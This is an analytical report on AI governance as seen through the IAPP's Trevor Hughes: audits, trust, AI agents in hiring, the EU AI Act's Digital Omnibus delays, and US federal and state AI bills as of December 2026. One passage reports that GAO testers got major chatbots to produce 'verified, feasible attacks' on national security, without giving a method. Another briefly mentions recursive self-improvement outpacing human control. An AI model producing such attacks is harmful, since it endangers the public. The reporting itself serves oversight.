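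Some evidence links outside audits to better outcomes. The Gender Shades study tested commercial face classifiers and published the companies' names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the named companies had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while a company not named in the first study had not. The comparison is small, but it suggests that publicity led to improvements that the companies' own processes had not. Compulsory audits may not be enough to repeat the effect, since the same work describes the early evidence from New York's hiring law as "cautionary".

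Hughes has focused on people inside organisations. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that outside auditing and verification are also needed because of the problems with voluntary self-governance. Casovan reported in December 2026 that interest in independent audits had grown quickly within a few months.

### Trust as an incentive

Hughes's argument about trust works best when the people who distrust a system can refuse to use it. ZoomInfo's customers can take their business elsewhere, but a rejected job applicant didn't choose the ranking software and may never learn what it did. The retailer in the illustration could therefore keep its 0.6 ratio for years without losing anyone's trust. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued similarly on the February 2026 panel that American law forbids discrimination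 in hiring, but applicants can hardly prove that a tool is biased unless its provider has to disclose how it works.

Governance staff think trust matters a great deal. In the IAPP's 2025 survey, 87% named reputation as a motive for their organisation's digital governance and 79% named consumer expectations. The same survey found that 87% of organisations would keep investing in governance even under deregulation. But in October 2026 LaLonde and Jones wrote that organisations were giving governance and compliance a lower priority, probably in part because they feared being left behind.

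The figures behind that are less dramatic. In the IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), a survey of nearly 600 professionals, 18% named their businesses' declining interest in governance as a top-three risk, and 20% named a lack of budget and resources. The respondents were reporting worries rather than measured cuts, and their jobs depend on these budgets. Even so, reputation doesn't seem to protect governance spending as reliably as the 2025 answers implied.

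### AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting in other software, make a one-off assessment much less useful. Suppose that a year after the purchase, the vendor adds an agent that rejects low-ranked applicants and books interviews with the rest. The tool that the retailer approved to advise recruiters now makes decisions. The retailer hasn't bought anything new, so the procurement team has no reason to start a review.

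Houlihan advised companies to make someone responsible for the decision to reassess a service when its abilities change. They should also limit what an agent may do, monitor its actions and make sure that a person can stop it. McDougall had warned the London meeting in 2025 that agents would raise the stakes because their decisions have consequences in the real world.

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies are not ready, though the firms behind the surveys sell products to address the problem. In AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 750 business leaders, 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned AI agents. The share that couldn't tell whether employees were using unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) reported on a survey by Saviynt, a company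 that manages access to computer systems.

More than 80% of organisations in the AvePoint survey said they could prevent unauthorised access to data, but between 62% and 72% of those had experienced unauthorised access involving AI. This is a reason to be cautious about self-assessed maturity grades, including the IAPP's.

Written policies alone can't fill the gap. According to PPC Land, a survey by OneTrust and the media company ISMG found that 35% of respondents had complete visibility of how their organisation used AI, while 21% relied on policies without active monitoring. The retailer would need a record of every rejection by its hiring agent and a recruiter with time to read a sample.

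## The EU AI Act and United States policy, 2023 to 2026

According to APPG AI, Hughes said at the House of Lords in March 2025 that the law must change when a new technology creates harms that nobody foresaw. His example was "The Right to Privacy", an article that the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published in the Harvard Law Review in 1890. Flexible film had made cameras small enough to hide, so strangers could photograph people without their knowledge. Warren and Brandeis argued that the law should respond by recognising a right "to be let alone".

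In this example, the law came late. New York didn't pass a privacy statute until 1903, and Georgia's supreme court recognised a right to privacy in 1905. The example doesn't support writing rules before the harms appear, and a year later Hughes expressed doubts about doing that.

In the same speech, Hughes said that privacy laws covered 10% of the world's population in 2020 and 82% in January 2025, which shows that legislatures can also move quickly. But the 82% must include India, because India has about 18% of the world's people and the United States, which had no national privacy law, has about 4%, leaving only 78% elsewhere. India passed its law in 2023 but had not yet brought it into operation in January 2025, so the 82% includes well over a billion people whom that law did not yet protect.

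### Hughes on AI law and existential risk in 2023

In May 2023 Hughes told InformationWeek that the United States had no comprehensive AI legislation and that "we don't have it anywhere in the world". He thought the EU might pass its AI Act that autumn. The Act took longer, and the EU published the final text in July 2024.

The interview took place soon after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI. Hughes was reluctant to call AI an existential threat. He worried about biased results, employees feeding confidential information into AI systems, who owns the copyright in their output, defamation, and sexual deepfakes. He also feared that people would stop believing the news. An American presidential election was approaching, many voters already distrusted the media, and a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon had just caused a brief stock market sell-off.

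Hughes's reluctance wasn't a denial, and he doesn't appear to have returned to the question in public. Lawyers and privacy staff already knew something about most of the harms on his list, which fits his view that they should move into AI governance.

In December 2026, his colleague Casovan reported under her own name that catastrophic risk was still the main topic in the United States, especially on the coasts, while other regions focused more on systems already in use. Participants in her Brussels panel that autumn worried that fear of catastrophe could draw attention away from current problems.

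The two kinds of risk are not always easy to separate. In the column *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the IAPP's Washington office, describes covert tests by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. In spring 2026 its staff got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce "verified, feasible attacks" that would harm national security and the economy. These attacks could be catastrophic, and the chatbots were already in wide use. A company's usual impact assessment, which covers how its own use of a chatbot could hurt people, would probably miss such attacks.

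### The panel in India

On 20 February 2026, Hughes moderated a panel at the India AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The panellists were Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Amanda Craig of Microsoft, the UK Information Commissioner John Edwards, and Denise Wong of Singapore's data protection regulator.

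Hughes opened by noting that the first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, a later one the AI Action Summit, and this one the AI Impact Summit. "There clearly is a deregulatory mood in the air," he said, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He added that the EU was scaling back some of the AI Act's requirements before they had fully taken effect. Yet about half the banners at the summit mentioned trust, safety or privacy.

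Hughes made that observation himself, then asked the panel whether governments were really deregulating or had just "gotten quiet" about the need for guardrails. He didn't say whether he welcomed the mood, but he argued that businesses have to manage risk with or without a law. He came closest to recommending a rule after Givens described how hard it is for job applicants to prove that software has discriminated against them. Hughes called this a case where additional regulation "might be helpful".

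#### Cookie banners

Hughes also had doubts about regulating harms before a technology is in wide use. He first called this "prescriptive" regulation and later corrected the word to "prospective", so his concern was more with the timing of rules than with their level of detail. His example was cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Privacy specialists were already debating cookies in the late 1990s, and Hughes knows the subject well from running the Network Advertising Initiative. Decades later, people routinely click through consent banners, and he was "not entirely sure" that the banners achieve what their designers hoped.

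Givens answered that regulators had correctly identified the harm but chosen the wrong remedy, leaving each user to read the disclosures and decide alone, when users had neither the time nor much choice between services. This explanation is better because advertisers were already tracking people with cookies in the late 1990s, so nobody had to predict the harm. The example works better as a warning to AI regulators not to rely on notices and consent. A job applicant who has to click "I agree" before software ranks the application is in much the same position as someone facing a cookie banner.

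Wong suggested a way to handle the timing problem Hughes had raised. Singapore legislates where the harm is already clear, as when it banned AI deepfakes of candidates during elections. For less settled harms in social media, it passed a broad law and put the details in codes of practice, which regulators can update more easily than a statute.

#### The case for existing law

The UK has no general AI law, but Edwards saw no gap in regulation for the AI applications available at the time. UK data protection law applies wherever a technology uses personal data, and it already requires companies to assess risks and build in privacy from the start. His office publishes guidance on how those duties apply to training a model, and has linked fairness requirements in the EU AI Act to principles already in the GDPR.

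Edwards's argument is convincing for much of the work of IAPP members, but it applies only where personal data is involved. Even where data protection law applies, it may cover only part of a problem. Edwards was investigating Grok, the chatbot linked to the social network X, and explained that his office handles the data behind a harmful image, while another regulator, Ofcom, handles its appearance on a child's screen. He called regulation "a little bit fragmented", which is close to the disorder Hughes finds inside companies.

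Givens's hiring example also shows a weakness in Edwards's case. British companies must carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data but don't have to publish them, so a rejected applicant would still lack the information Givens wanted disclosed.

### The dispute over the Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because other countries copy them or because companies find it simpler to apply them everywhere. Hughes told the panel that more than 120 countries now have privacy laws and that many of these descend from the GDPR. He said the AI Act, by contrast, "has not taken off around the world", and "we don't see a Brussels effect happening on AI". He then asked Wong whether this was because harm is hard to foresee.

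Hughes had sounded more positive in London eleven months earlier, when he said the AI Act was "having a significant influence" and mentioned new laws in American states and a major standard coming in South Korea. The two statements are compatible if he meant that lawmakers study the Act without adopting it. Or he may have changed his mind after the EU started to soften the Act.

Givens disputed the claim "a little bit". Colorado had passed a law on high-risk AI, as the EU had, and other states were considering similar ones. New transparency laws in California and New York resembled the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Utah had just passed a law on regulatory sandboxes, which the AI Act also provides for. Sandboxes give companies some leeway while they work out how the rules apply to a new product.

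These similarities don't prove that the states copied the EU. Givens herself said that Colorado's lawmakers would never call their law a copycat, and the law had not yet taken effect when she spoke. Zweifel-Keegan describes New York's law and a similar one in Illinois as "copycat" versions of California's. If that is right, the two laws are better evidence of California's influence than of the EU's.

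Hughes is probably right about countries, since nothing like the wave of GDPR-style laws has followed the AI Act. But it is early to compare the two, because the GDPR had applied for more than seven years when he spoke, while most of the AI Act's rules didn't apply until six months later. Some evidence also suggests that companies are spreading the EU's rules. Casovan wrote after the IAPP's Brussels congress in November 2026 that the rules for high-risk systems were starting to shape how European and multinational companies design and use AI. Her impression came from a conference full of people preparing to comply, so it may not hold for companies in general.

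### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The softening of the AI Act that Hughes mentioned in India became law that summer as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments. The European Parliament (2026) approved it on 16 June, and the Council of the European Union (2026), which represents the member states' governments, did so on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start six days later, but the omnibus postponed them by 16 months. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year.

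The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans, on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, and most of the rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, with enforcement |
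| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; a duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox running in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

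The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs among the high-risk uses. A European retailer buying the applicant-ranking tool in the earlier illustration would therefore not face the Act's main duties until December 2027, but data protection and discrimination law would apply from the first day.

#### Why the EU delayed the rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus, attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies mainly to delays in the technical standards and in the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards, on quality management, only in October 2026. The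 others were still in development.

This complicates Hughes's argument about preparing people before the laws arrive. A company with a fully trained team in August 2026 could have listed its AI systems and assessed their risks, but it would have had no official standard to work to. The standards bodies and national authorities need experts too, so a shortage of people may have contributed to the delay, although the regulation's explanation doesn't mention one.

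The delay also weakens the incentive to prepare early. Companies that trained staff for August 2026 spent the money sooner than they had to, and those that waited gained more than a year. But companies now have time to do what Hughes recommends. Roccia, who heads the IAPP's European office, reported in *A view from Brussels* from the same IAPP congress in November 2026 that many speakers advised against predicting regulation and preferred to work on known problems. Roccia had warned the London meeting in 2025 that a pause in lawmaking would not necessarily bring legal certainty.

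#### Changes to the duties

One amendment loosened the Act's training requirement. The original Act obliged organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". EU lawmakers concluded that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The Act still requires competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed that rule. Hughes doesn't appear to have commented on either change, even though the IAPP's mission would allow him to defend training requirements.

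Another amendment eases the conflict between privacy and bias testing. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The omnibus extends that permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. A European retailer could therefore use such data to test a hiring tool itself.

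The omnibus therefore loosened some rules, delayed others and added a ban. Hughes's description of requirements being dialled back "a little bit" has proved accurate. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, criticised the omnibus in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) for changing too little. Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had mainly given itself more time.

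### United States law in December 2026

Hughes has said more about privacy law in the United States than about AI law. In about 2022 he told Business NH Magazine that the country was an outlier among major industrial nations because it had no national privacy policy. He also said the IAPP projected that the world would need 1.5 million to 2.5 million privacy professionals within five to ten years. That looks very high given that the IAPP has about 90,000 members today, even though many privacy workers don't belong to it. In 2023 Hughes told InformationWeek that he was concerned about the lack of a national privacy law while individual states passed their own.

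AI law has developed similarly. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. A central issue is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the draft would override state laws on AI development, so laws on how employers use AI, such as New York City's rules on hiring software, might survive. A safety group complained that the draft did too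 little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The states have meanwhile passed their own laws. California enacted a law on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, in 2025, and New York and Illinois have similar ones. Zweifel-Keegan says these laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have to test the models before release, maintain a safety framework and report serious incidents. Only a few companies build such models, so the laws create little direct work for a bank or hospital that buys AI. Privacy, employment and consumer law matter more for most of the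 people Hughes wants to train.

State regulators also plan to enforce existing privacy law more actively. Michael Macko, the enforcement chief of California's privacy agency, told the IAPP's Washington summit in spring 2026 that "the army is amassing troops".

By December the debate had moved on to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems in a cycle that could outpace human control. A House bill by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require developers to report quarterly on how far they have automated their research and how closely people supervise it. Experts appointed by California's governor recommended similar reports in November. Zweifel-Keegan sees these proposals as a shift from regulating models to regulating the speed of their development. Hughes usually talks about a very different subject, the corporate uses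 of AI.

### Hughes's position on pending laws

Hughes doesn't appear to have taken a public position on federal pre-emption of state AI laws, or on whether the United States should adopt something like the EU AI Act. The IAPP's policy neutrality would explain that. The association also has little to lose by staying neutral, because a single federal law could create a large new market for training, as Hughes predicted for privacy, and differing state laws give companies a reason to hire people who can keep track of them.

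His speeches in 2026 seem to have kept to the broad themes of history and trust. V2 Security's *A Call to Action* (2026), the programme entry for his keynote in Copenhagen on 7 May, describes a talk on how societies have responded to new technology and what this suggests about the future. He used Warren and Brandeis similarly in London.

The debate at the IAPP's own conferences was broader. Madeline Hughes, Dinzeo and colleagues (2026) reported in *IAPP Global Summit puts focus on technology’s human cost*, for the legal news service MLex, that speakers in Washington reached no consensus on how to regulate advanced technology, though several argued that rules and innovation are compatible. The IAPP's account of the same summit (2026) describes a move from introductory sessions on the EU AI Act to practical advice and discussions between regulators and companies. Houlihan noticed a similar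 change at the Seattle conference in October, where the discussion was about risk assessments, audits and human oversight.
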